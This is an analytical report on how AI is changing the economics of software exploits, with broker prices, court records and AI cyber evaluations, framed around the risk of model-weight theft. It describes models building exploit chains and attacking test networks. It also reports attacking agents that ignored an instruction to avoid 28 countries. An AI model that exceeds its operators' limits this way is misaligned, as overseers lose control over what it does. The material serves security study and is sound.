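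Offers for the best phone exploits rose steeply before AI had much effect on the search for flaws. Zerodium's top offer for Android grew 25-fold in under four years, though the 2019 figure was for an exploit that needed no click and stayed on the phone afterwards. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites people in the industry who attribute such increases to better defences, which made exploits more complex and slower to build. Operation Zero attributed its own increase to "high demand on the market".

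Probably no one has collected $20 million. According to CPO Magazine, the simplest explanation for the offer was that Operation Zero never meant to pay anywhere near the maximum. Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs the company, suggested instead that rival brokers were probably paying more than their outdated public lists showed, according to SecurityWeek. Both explanations could be true, because a very high maximum is free advertising for a broker that wants researchers to get in touch, and a broker with enough suppliers has little reason to update its list.

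Sellers' asking prices are no more reliable. In 2016 a seller on a criminal forum asked $90,000 for a Windows exploit, when Zerodium indicated that it might pay about $30,000 for a similar one (Krebs on Security, 2016). Hacking Team bargained the price of its exclusive Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* proposes a rule of thumb that brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximums, but too few sales to brokers are public to test it.

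Endgame's subscription is unusual because it gives a price for a large supply of exploits. At its 2011 rate of $100,000 each, the 50 zero-days in RAND's example would have cost $5 million, half the budget of an OC4 state operation and five times that of an OC3 criminal group. The US National Security Agency could afford far more, since it budgeted $25.1 million for covert purchases of software flaws in 2013 alone.

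### The Williams case

Williams worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the American government and close allies. Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet. Williams had legitimate access to that network, copied the code onto a portable hard drive, and sold it under the name "John Taylor". He became the company's general manager during the thefts. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

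Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes a court document that made some of the contract terms public. The first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000. In December 2023 Williams signed one for $2 million, an amount the court document called "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the broker had advertised that September. A third, in June 2025, promised $500,000, split into a first payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. The broker paid only after checking that the code worked, and offered more if it kept working. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

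Williams received $1.3 million for eight components, an average of $162,500 each, but the contracts were worth up to $4 million, or up to $500,000 each. Comparing the $162,500 with the advertised $20 million, of which it is less than 1 per cent, makes the broker look less generous than it was, because the $20 million was the top price for complete phone chains and the Justice Department calls Williams's goods "components". The court papers do not identify the software that his tools attacked. The $2 million contract was for a tenth of the advertised maximum and ten times the advertised minimum.

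If the Justice Department's total is right, Williams cannot have collected the full $2 million. Zero Day notes that the court document puts his upfront payments "in excess of" $1.3 million, so he may have received somewhat more. Either way, much of the agreed price depended on later payments. A database that recorded the contract as a $2 million sale would overstate what Williams received.

The tools were worth much more to Trenchant. Williams told the FBI that the loss of two of them had cost the company about $35 million. Prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution, but the judge set the companies' restitution at $10 million, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, as Zero Day later reported. Even $10 million is several times what Williams received. Trenchant could sell its tools to several trusted governments, while Williams was an anonymous seller of stolen goods with few other possible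 buyers. He had also spent nothing on development, so his prices are a poor guide to what it costs to make an exploit.

The stolen tools did not remain exclusive. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold, and he kept selling. The American government says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

### Which brokers still operate

On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury and the State Department imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk and Operation Zero. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the sanctions freeze their property within American jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. This was the first use of a 2022 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions make business harder for Operation Zero but do not shut down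 a Russian company that paid Williams in cryptocurrency and advertises that its customers are outside NATO.

The government also targeted two companies in the Gulf. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies them as Special Technology Services, a UAE company that Zelenyuk controls, and Advance Security Solutions, a newer broker that operates in the UAE and Uzbekistan.

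Zerodium closed in 2025, but in 2026 Crowdfense was still advertising up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit that needs no click and $5 million for an Android one, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. China once had open buying programmes. TrendAI found an archived price list from one, Nvwa, but says changes in Chinese regulation have since hidden most such programmes from the public. With Zerodium gone and Operation Zero under sanctions, public knowledge of broker prices now depends heavily on Crowdfense, and a change in its list might reflect one company's needs more than the market's.

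### Why software makers pay less

Software makers also pay for flaws, through bug bounties. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million and doubled its maximum for attacks over short-range radio to $1 million (discussed in Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). Google's largest single reward at the time of ForkLog's report was $605,000, paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws. Google's bounties in 2025 totaled about $17 million, less than the $20 million that Operation Zero once advertised for a single chain.

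Software companies pay bounties so they can fix flaws, whereas a broker pays for secrecy and expects a tool that works reliably, sometimes with months of support. A researcher who takes the bounty earns less but gets public credit, avoids the legal risk of dealing with a broker like Operation Zero, and knows that no government will use the flaw to spy on a journalist. Apple can therefore attract some sellers without matching Crowdfense's prices.

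TrendAI provides a useful comparison, though it is an interested party. It runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the software's maker, and Pwn2Own, a contest with cash prizes for breaking into fully updated products. The table compares Crowdfense's offers with Pwn2Own prizes from 2023 and 2024.

| Product | Crowdfense offer | Pwn2Own prize |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, full chain | $5 million to $7 million | $250,000 |
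| Desktop browser, full chain | $1.5 million (Chrome) | $85,000 to $200,000 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | $500,000 | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| Extra permissions on Windows | $100,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 |

Crowdfense offers at least 20 times the contest prize for phone exploits, but only two or three times the prize for an escape from a virtual machine. Data centres run many virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on each physical machine to keep customers apart. An escape lets an attacker break out of one into the physical machine. Some of the difference for phones comes from Crowdfense's stricter terms, since its price is for exploit chains that need no click from the user. The rest suggests that brokers' customers will pay an unusually large amount to get into phones secretly.

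### Few prices for the software around model weights

Phone and browser exploits dominate brokers' price lists because the brokers' customers are mostly governments that want to watch particular people. A model's weights sit in data centres, behind login systems, cloud management tools, virtual machines and network equipment. A phone exploit might help an attacker target an AI company's employee, but it would not by itself give access to the machines that hold the weights.

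The Crowdfense prices that TrendAI reproduces include some for products a data centre might use. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for a virtual machine escape and the same amount for exploits of the web servers Apache and Microsoft IIS. It offers $250,000 for exploits of Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint, and $100,000 for exploits of firewalls and network equipment from Cisco, Fortinet and several others. An exploit that gives a Linux user extra permissions also earns $100,000. The list includes some widely used remote-access products, such as Ivanti's, without a price. It has no entries for the services that check employees' logins, the control systems of the big cloud companies, or the software that runs AI chips.

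At the listed prices, the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 operation would cover a firewall exploit and a virtual machine escape with $400,000 left over, but not a Chrome chain at $1.5 million. However, a criminal group could not simply order these exploits from Crowdfense. The list shows what the company pays researchers, and it sells to a vetted group of institutions. A criminal group would have to find a less scrupulous seller, outbid Crowdfense, or develop the exploits itself.

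TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and similar equipment are underpriced, because a single one can give access to hundreds of organisations. It thinks this is why spies with limited budgets favour them. The low price may equally mean that these products are easier to break, so sellers have more exploits to offer. Under either explanation, an AI company that relies on this equipment is at risk, because an attacker could get past the edge of its network for far less than the headline prices suggest.

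Some buyers want exploits for data-centre software, even though few prices for them are published. SecurityWeek reported that Zerodium once raised its offer for escapes from VMware's virtual machines from $100,000 to $200,000 and then to $500,000 within a year. Zerodium's founder said government customers needed them. According to Lawfare, the Matrix Cup, a Chinese hacking contest with $2.75 million in prizes in 2024, gave its award for best vulnerability to a flaw in a leading system for managing virtual machines.

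The lack of prices for exploits against the cloud companies' own systems probably has more to do with how the software works. A phone exploit can work on millions of devices, and some owners will be slow to update. A cloud company runs its control software itself and can fix a flaw everywhere as soon as it learns of it. Researchers cannot get a copy to study, and an exploit might work against only one provider. Such exploits are therefore hard to develop and risky to buy, so a standard price may never have formed. An intelligence service that wanted one might assign its own staff to develop it, and the cost would not appear on any price list.

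Attackers also have other ways to break in, which limits what they will pay for an exploit. Ellis cites the security company Mandiant, which found that attackers got in through exploits in 33 per cent of the break-ins it investigated for its 2025 report, and through stolen credentials in 16 per cent. An attacker who has an engineer's working password for the right cloud account may not need a $500,000 exploit.

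## What it costs to find a flaw with AI

Brokers list prices for finished exploits, which reveal little about the cost of finding the underlying flaws. The best-known figure for finding a flaw with AI is $50, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and at first released only to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000.

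### A thousand runs for one flaw

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. Each run cost less than $20 on average. If every run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw, there would be a 37 per cent chance of missing it after a thousand runs. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would require about 3,000 runs, costing up to $60,000. These estimates are rough, because the runs were not identical and the assumed odds are based on a single success.

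The same search produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 50, each cost around $400. But Anthropic considered the 27-year-old flaw the most critical of the OpenBSD findings, and it lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not read its files. A thief looking for model weights would apparently have got nothing useful for the $20,000.

Anthropic also searched FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. Carlini and colleagues discuss one in detail, a 16-year-old flaw that they thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

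Both totals appear to cover only the cost of running the model, not the researchers' pay or the fees of the outside contractors Anthropic hired to check reports before sending them to software makers. An attacker could save some of that money by ignoring doubtful reports and working on whichever looks most promising, whereas a software maker has to deal with every report it receives.

### Comparing $50 with $2.5 million

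Some popular accounts treat the cost of the successful run as the cost of discovery. One article, *Claude Mythos*, is subtitled "The $50 Discovery That Changed Cybersecurity Economics". Comparing that $50 with the $2.5 million that the broker Zerodium offered for an Android exploit in 2019 makes breaking into systems seem to have become 50,000 times cheaper.

The ratio of 50,000 is so high mostly because it counts only the run that found the flaw and ignores the other 999. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw includes all 1,000. Counting them all lowers the ratio to about 125.

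The 125-fold gap between Zerodium's $2.5 million offer and Anthropic's $20,000 search doesn't show how much cheaper an Android exploit chain has become, because the two products are so different. Zerodium wanted a chain that took over a phone without a click from its owner and stayed there afterwards. Anthropic's search produced a way to crash OpenBSD machines. The $2.5 million was also a buyer's offer, which has to cover the seller's profit and the value of secrecy, while the $20,000 was an expense.

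### The same browser flaw, a few months later

Repeating one search with newer models is a better way to measure how costs change. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, asked seven publicly available models to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was not in the models' training data. Eight months earlier, the best model had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In the latest test, one of the models found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

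The $350 bought nothing, so dividing it by $4.24 does not measure a fall in price. Xint also gives a shorter timetable, in which the flaw was out of reach in May, cost $43 to find in July and cost $4 in September. The two timetables do not obviously match, but the July and September figures are both for successful attempts, and the cost fell tenfold between them.

Xint has an interest in showing that attacks are getting cheaper. More importantly, it knew that V8 contained a critical flaw before it started. An attacker does not know which programs contain a flaw that the model can find, so they also have to pay for the searches that find nothing.

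Knowing where to look can make a flaw much easier to find. In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. Dan Lorenc's team was preparing corrected versions of the software. According to Lorenc, quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team learned that something was coming up in PHP and independently found the same flaw that night.

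In the announcement for its talk *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*, Xint accepts that software makers need to count the human effort of checking flaws, deciding which matter and fixing them, as well as the cost of running a model. Attackers don't need to fix the flaws, but they have other work to do.

### From a flaw to a usable exploit

Someone who has found a flaw still has to confirm that it is real, build a reliable exploit, combine it with others if needed, test the result on a realistic copy of the target, and use it without alerting the victim. AI now helps with most of this work, though the evidence is much stronger for building exploits than for avoiding detection.

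The amount of checking needed depends heavily on the kind of flaw. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the paper that introduced CyberGym, a test of how well models can reproduce known flaws, also reported 759 crashes that people narrowed down to nine confirmed zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes. When Anthropic sent the maker of Firefox 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 proved real. Those flaws were mistakes in handling memory, which automatic tools can reliably confirm. Carlini and colleagues say they have no equally dependable check for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

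Anthropic's tests also show that few flaws lead to complete control of a program. Mythos Preview tried once at each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes in the two least serious categories and a handful in the next two, but it gained full control in only ten cases. That was still a considerable advance, because earlier Claude models had never gained full control.

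Mythos Preview had mixed results when Anthropic asked it for working exploits:

- It found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, without human help after the first request. The exploit gave complete control of a server over the internet.
- It found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger from a distance, but could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans, because of Linux's layered defences.
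- It succeeded with Linux flaws that require an attacker to be on the machine already. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control.
- It found a flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines apart, but failed to produce a working exploit.

The last of these matters most for data centres. Anthropic thought the flaw could conceivably be part of a chain of exploits, but on its own it would not earn the $500,000 that Crowdfense offers for a virtual machine escape.

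Exploit building has improved faster than these failures might suggest. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same set of already patched Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then join them together. Opus 4.6 could already find flaws, so Mythos Preview's improvement was mainly in exploiting them.

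AI has also shortened the first step in turning a published patch into an exploit, which is triggering the flaw that the patch fixed. Anthropic tested six of its models on 18 patches. Opus 4.5 triggered two of the flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview triggered 14, the first of them in about 12 minutes. Triggering a flaw can mean only crashing the program, so these results were still short of usable exploits. But a user who waits a week to install a patch now gives attackers a better chance than before.

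### The cost of a complete chain

In August 2026 the security company XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to build a complete exploit chain for Chrome. The chain used three zero-days and let a web page run code on a Windows computer as soon as the page loaded. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the work took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome exploit.

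XBOW calculated the $40,000 from its own records, and the figure excludes salaries and months of preparation. The company set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete Chrome chain took two months. The models searched for flaws and wrote first drafts of the exploit, while the researchers chose targets, challenged the models' results and decided which pieces to combine. Google already knew about one of the flaws XBOW planned to use, and XBOW could replace it only because it had prepared spares.

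The Hacker News quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the chain with the AI agents, as saying that before language models such a chain took a team of four about six to nine months. That is two to three years of one person's work, or $400,000 to $600,000 at an assumed $200,000 per person per year, a range that includes the $500,000 RAND quoted in 2024 for buying or developing a Chrome exploit. Adding a week of one expert's pay to XBOW's AI charges gives about $45,000. The cost of another Chrome chain may therefore have fallen by roughly a factor of ten for an experienced team that has already done the preparation. The salary is a guess and the earlier figure is one expert's recollection, but both estimates do cover a complete chain.

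The research group Epoch AI tried to find out what a less skilled attacker could do. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. The model built an exploit for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit. A user who visited the attacker's page would have exposed the files on their computer, including saved passwords.

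The $1,000 has the same weakness as Anthropic's $50, though to a lesser degree. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. The $1,000 is still a fair estimate of the cost of attacking the next version once the preparation is complete. It does not cover finding zero-days from nothing, because every attack began with a fix that pointed to a flaw. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla did not know about at the time and has since patched.

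Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, without success. XBOW had succeeded with less than half as much, using a different model directed by specialists. The two projects differed in too many ways to show whether the model or the specialists explain XBOW's success, but they suggest that spending money is not yet enough on its own to produce a Chrome exploit.

| Who measured | What the money bought | Published cost | What the figure leaves out |
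|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | A flaw that crashes OpenBSD machines, and several dozen lesser findings | Under $20,000 | Apparently staff and outside checkers |
| Carlini and colleagues | Several flaws in FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Apparently staff and outside checkers |
| Xint | One flaw in V8 that Xint knew was there | $4.24 | The search for a program with a flaw to find, and any exploit |
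| XBOW, as reported by The Hacker News | A complete Chrome chain | About $40,000 | Salaries and months of earlier work |
| Ament and colleagues | An exploit for one Firefox version, starting from a published fix | About $1,000 | Preparation, which brought total spending above $100,000 |
| Ament and colleagues | No working Chrome exploit | About $100,000 | Staff |

All six rows concern browsers or open-source software, which anyone can download and test on their own computer. None of the figures is a good guide to the cost of attacking a cloud company's private control software, which outsiders cannot get a copy of.

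### Restricted, public and open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration lets the companies choose their customers and watch for misuse. But XBOW's chain and Xint's test both used publicly available models, so restricting the strongest models does not keep all of this ability from attackers.

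Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without supervision. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models.

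The ExploitBench test measured how far the models got towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such work, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Because the models were given the flaws at the start, the whole difference lay in turning them into exploits.

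The institutes also used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most successful completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

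These results give little idea of how well a model would avoid detection. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Its designers had also made sure there was a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. A frontier AI company should be a much harder target.

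The assessment of open-weight models went out of date within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiments support the finding.

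GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models. The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a somewhat shorter lag for the previous version. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released in February.

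If the lag stays this long, software makers have about half a year to use a new closed model to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a comparable one. The delay does not protect against people who already have access to the closed model or who can get around its safeguards.

### What attackers have used so far

If AI had made zero-days cheap for attackers, we might expect attackers to use many more of them. The best recent figures are in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Markovic reports that researchers and companies disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

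AI probably accounts for much of the increase in disclosures, but the public records cannot show how much. They have no standard label for flaws that AI found, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without registering them. A few software makers also account for many of the new entries. Among the flaws that Google thought AI had probably discovered, half would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google's researchers attribute this difference largely to which systems people use the models to examine, since research programmes tend to choose important ones.

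The number of flaws used in attacks has grown more slowly than the number disclosed. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11. Google concluded that the growth comes from attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

The monthly averages fit that conclusion. Attackers used about 10.6 flaws a month in 2025 and 17.6 in 2026, an increase of seven. If the totals include the zero-days, they account for three of those seven, and flaws the software's maker already knew about account for the other four. The rise in zero-days is still substantial, at more than a third, and Google can count only the ones that somebody detects.

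An attacker who uses known flaws pays nothing to find them. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a product that gives staff remote access to computers. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. The discovery helped defenders, who got a patch, but it also helped attackers who reached customers who had not yet installed it.

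A larger campaign began on 31 August, when a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws in print-management software that had become public four days earlier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, cites the security company GreyNoise, which counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator used a cheap open-weight model and broke into the first victim in less than four hours. The agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. That might not matter to someone attacking hundreds of organisations, but a thief trying to stay hidden inside one AI company would need agents that followed instructions.

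The first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit dates from May 2026. Google said it had "high confidence that the actor likely leveraged an AI model" to find the flaw and build the exploit (Pan, 2026, *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*). The flaw was in a popular open-source system administration tool, and the group planned to attack many victims at once. The criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google then told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a patch followed.

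## Whether exploit prices have fallen, and what a fall would mean

The figures published in 2026 show that finding flaws has become cheaper, but not that exploit prices have generally fallen. Crowdfense, the main broker that still publishes a price list, offered the same amounts in spring 2026 as in 2024. Evidence from actual sales is older. The most recent sale for which court papers give terms was the last of Peter Williams's contracts with a Russian broker, in June 2025.

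Claims that prices have collapsed tend to compare the cost of finding a flaw with what a broker might have paid for a finished exploit. Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), a security company's newsletter, describes a flaw in the website software WordPress that an AI found for about $25. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for a WordPress exploit, but only for a secret one. Attackers had a working exploit for this flaw 72 hours after WordPress users got a patch on 17 July, too late to sell it as a secret.

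### Offers and bounties in 2026

In April 2026, TrendAI found that Crowdfense's price list was still the one from its 2024 programme. This is weak evidence that prices have held steady, because Crowdfense seldom changes its list. It announced programmes in 2018, 2019 and 2024, so its offers could be well above or below current market prices.

Even before 2026, Crowdfense's offers for different exploits changed by different amounts. Its top offer for an iPhone exploit chain rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, while its offer for Chrome on Windows stayed at $1.5 million.

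The largest known cut came in August 2025, when Operation Zero lowered its offer for phone exploits from $20 million to $2.5 million, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. The cut came months before the release of the AI models that made discovery much cheaper, and the $20 million was probably never a serious price. In the same month, a start-up began advertising $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone.

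Bounties for ordinary flaws are too erratic to show a trend. Wordfence, which pays researchers for reporting flaws in WordPress software, paid an average of $95.92 per accepted report in February 2026 and $205.86 in April (Wordfence, 2026). Dividing the monthly totals by these averages gives about 257 reports in February and 180 in April. The average most likely more than doubled because researchers sent in a different mix of flaws, though someone who saw only the averages might conclude that flaws were becoming scarce.

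### What criminals advertise

The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on underground sites from January to October 2026. In *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, Antipov (2026) reports that Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the offers, WordPress for 15 per cent, and the firewall maker Fortinet and the operating system Linux for 7 per cent each. About a third of the exploits would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and 27 per cent would give extra permissions to an attacker who was already inside. Some deals closed in under six hours.

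Several of these products are common in corporate networks, so the underground market is more relevant to an AI company than the phone exploits that dominate brokers' lists. But BI.ZONE counted sellers' claims, and nobody has independently confirmed that the exploits work. Only a quarter of the advertisements claimed that the exploit worked on current versions of the software.

BI.ZONE also found that 77 per cent of the flaws on sale were never publicly described, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). If the flaws are real, most of them stayed secret even while AI was searching popular software on a large scale. The share of real flaws that stayed secret is at most 77 per cent and could be much lower, because fraudulently advertised flaws that don't exist would never be described, and flaws advertised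 in October had only weeks to be described.

Individual asking prices vary widely. In May 2026 one seller asked $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, another program for building websites (Positive Technologies, *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale*, 2026). Two weeks later another seller asked $11,000 for an exploit against a product that the advertisement did not name (Positive Technologies, *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access*, 2026). In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $100,000 for a Joomla exploit. The drop from $100,000 to $80,000 is weak evidence that prices have fallen, because it compares a broker's maximum offer with a criminal's initial asking price.

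Many criminals do not need a secret flaw. TrendAI studied underground markets from January 2023 to January 2026 and found lasting demand for exploits of flaws that were already public, known as n-days. An n-day often serves the same purpose as a zero-day and costs less, which limits what a criminal will pay for a zero-day.

### Cheaper to make, or worth less

The price of exploits could fall because they have become cheaper to make. More people could then afford one, and a company would have a larger number of capable attackers to worry about. The price could also fall because exploits stop working sooner, as other people find the same flaws and software makers fix them. Buyers would then pay less because each exploit would be useful for less time.

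The difference is clear from what an attacker pays for each month the exploit works. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Price | Working life | Cost per month of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1,000,000 | 5 years | About $16,700 |
| Exploits become cheaper to make | $200,000 | 5 years | About $3,300 |
| Others find the flaw sooner | $200,000 | 6 months | About $33,300 |

A broker's list would show the same 80 per cent fall in price in both cases. But the cost of a month of access falls to a fifth of its earlier level in the first case and doubles in the second.

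The second case is less reassuring for an AI company than for someone whose phone a government wants to monitor for years, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. If the thief can do that in a few weeks, an exploit that lasts six months is enough, and its price has still fallen from $1 million to $200,000. A short life helps the company mainly if the theft is slow, for example because the thief has to explore the network for months or move the data out gradually. It also helps if the thief has to buy the exploit long before using it.

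Prices could also fall for a third reason: buyers may start making their own exploits. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York security firm, raises the possibility that some customers will believe AI can supply all the exploits they need. Demand would then drop while the number of capable attackers rose, and sales records would not include the exploits those attackers made.

Attack counts do not show whether exploits have become cheaper or shorter-lived. Google saw attackers use 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes for recent years. In the first eight months of 2026 Google recorded 11 a month, a rate that would give about 130 over a full year. The Russian security company Informzashchita saw attacks through zero-days double in the first half of 2026, according to CNews' *Число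 атак через уязвимости нулевого дня выросло вдвое* (2026). Cheaper exploits would produce such a rise, but so would exploits that stop working sooner, because an owner who expects to lose an exploit soon has reason to use it now.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

The usual baseline is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study based on a private collection of zero-days. Ellis reports that RAND found the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years and that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 per cent of them each year. Ellis calls the 6.9 years a median, but RAND's later study of model weights gives the median as five years, so 6.9 is probably the mean.

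At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the owner of 50 zero-days would expect to lose about three in the first year. If AI made rediscovery ten times as likely, they would lose about 28. A state could then no longer build up a stock over many years and would have to keep replacing it. Nobody has shown that the rate has risen tenfold, but Ellis thinks RAND's lifetimes "almost certainly" overstate how long flaws last in 2026. The RAND collection was also small, and it came from people who were good at finding flaws that others had missed.

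The most striking recent figures measure how soon attacks follow disclosure, not what exploits cost. The Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks attacks, put the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to the first detected attack at minus eight hours in July 2026, down from 21.5 days in 2025. Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, takes the negative average to mean that most of the flaws were zero-days when attackers used them. The average alone cannot show that, because a few flaws that attackers had used for months before disclosure could pull it below zero.

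The project separately reports that more than 80 per cent of the exploits it tracks targeted undisclosed flaws. The security company VulnCheck found 29 per cent for 2025, according to RootShell's *Zero-Day Exploit Surge* (2026). Differences in what the two count probably explain much of the gap, since a rise from 29 to 80 per cent in seven months would be extraordinary. Neither figure measures how long the attackers had known about the flaws, and attackers do not publish when they found them.

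Two parties have sometimes found the same flaw. Google already knew about one of the flaws that XBOW had planned to use in its Chrome exploit. Ellis describes a 2025 case in which Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google, found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers were apparently preparing to use. Ellis calls it the first public case of an AI agent stopping an exploit before anyone used it.

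The number of disclosed flaws is also growing faster than forecasters expected. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, FIRST, an international association of security teams, now predicts about 66,000 for 2026, after the actual number ran 46 per cent above its February forecast. FIRST names AI-assisted discovery as one of three causes. Some of those disclosures must have made somebody's secret exploit useless, but the total does not show how many.

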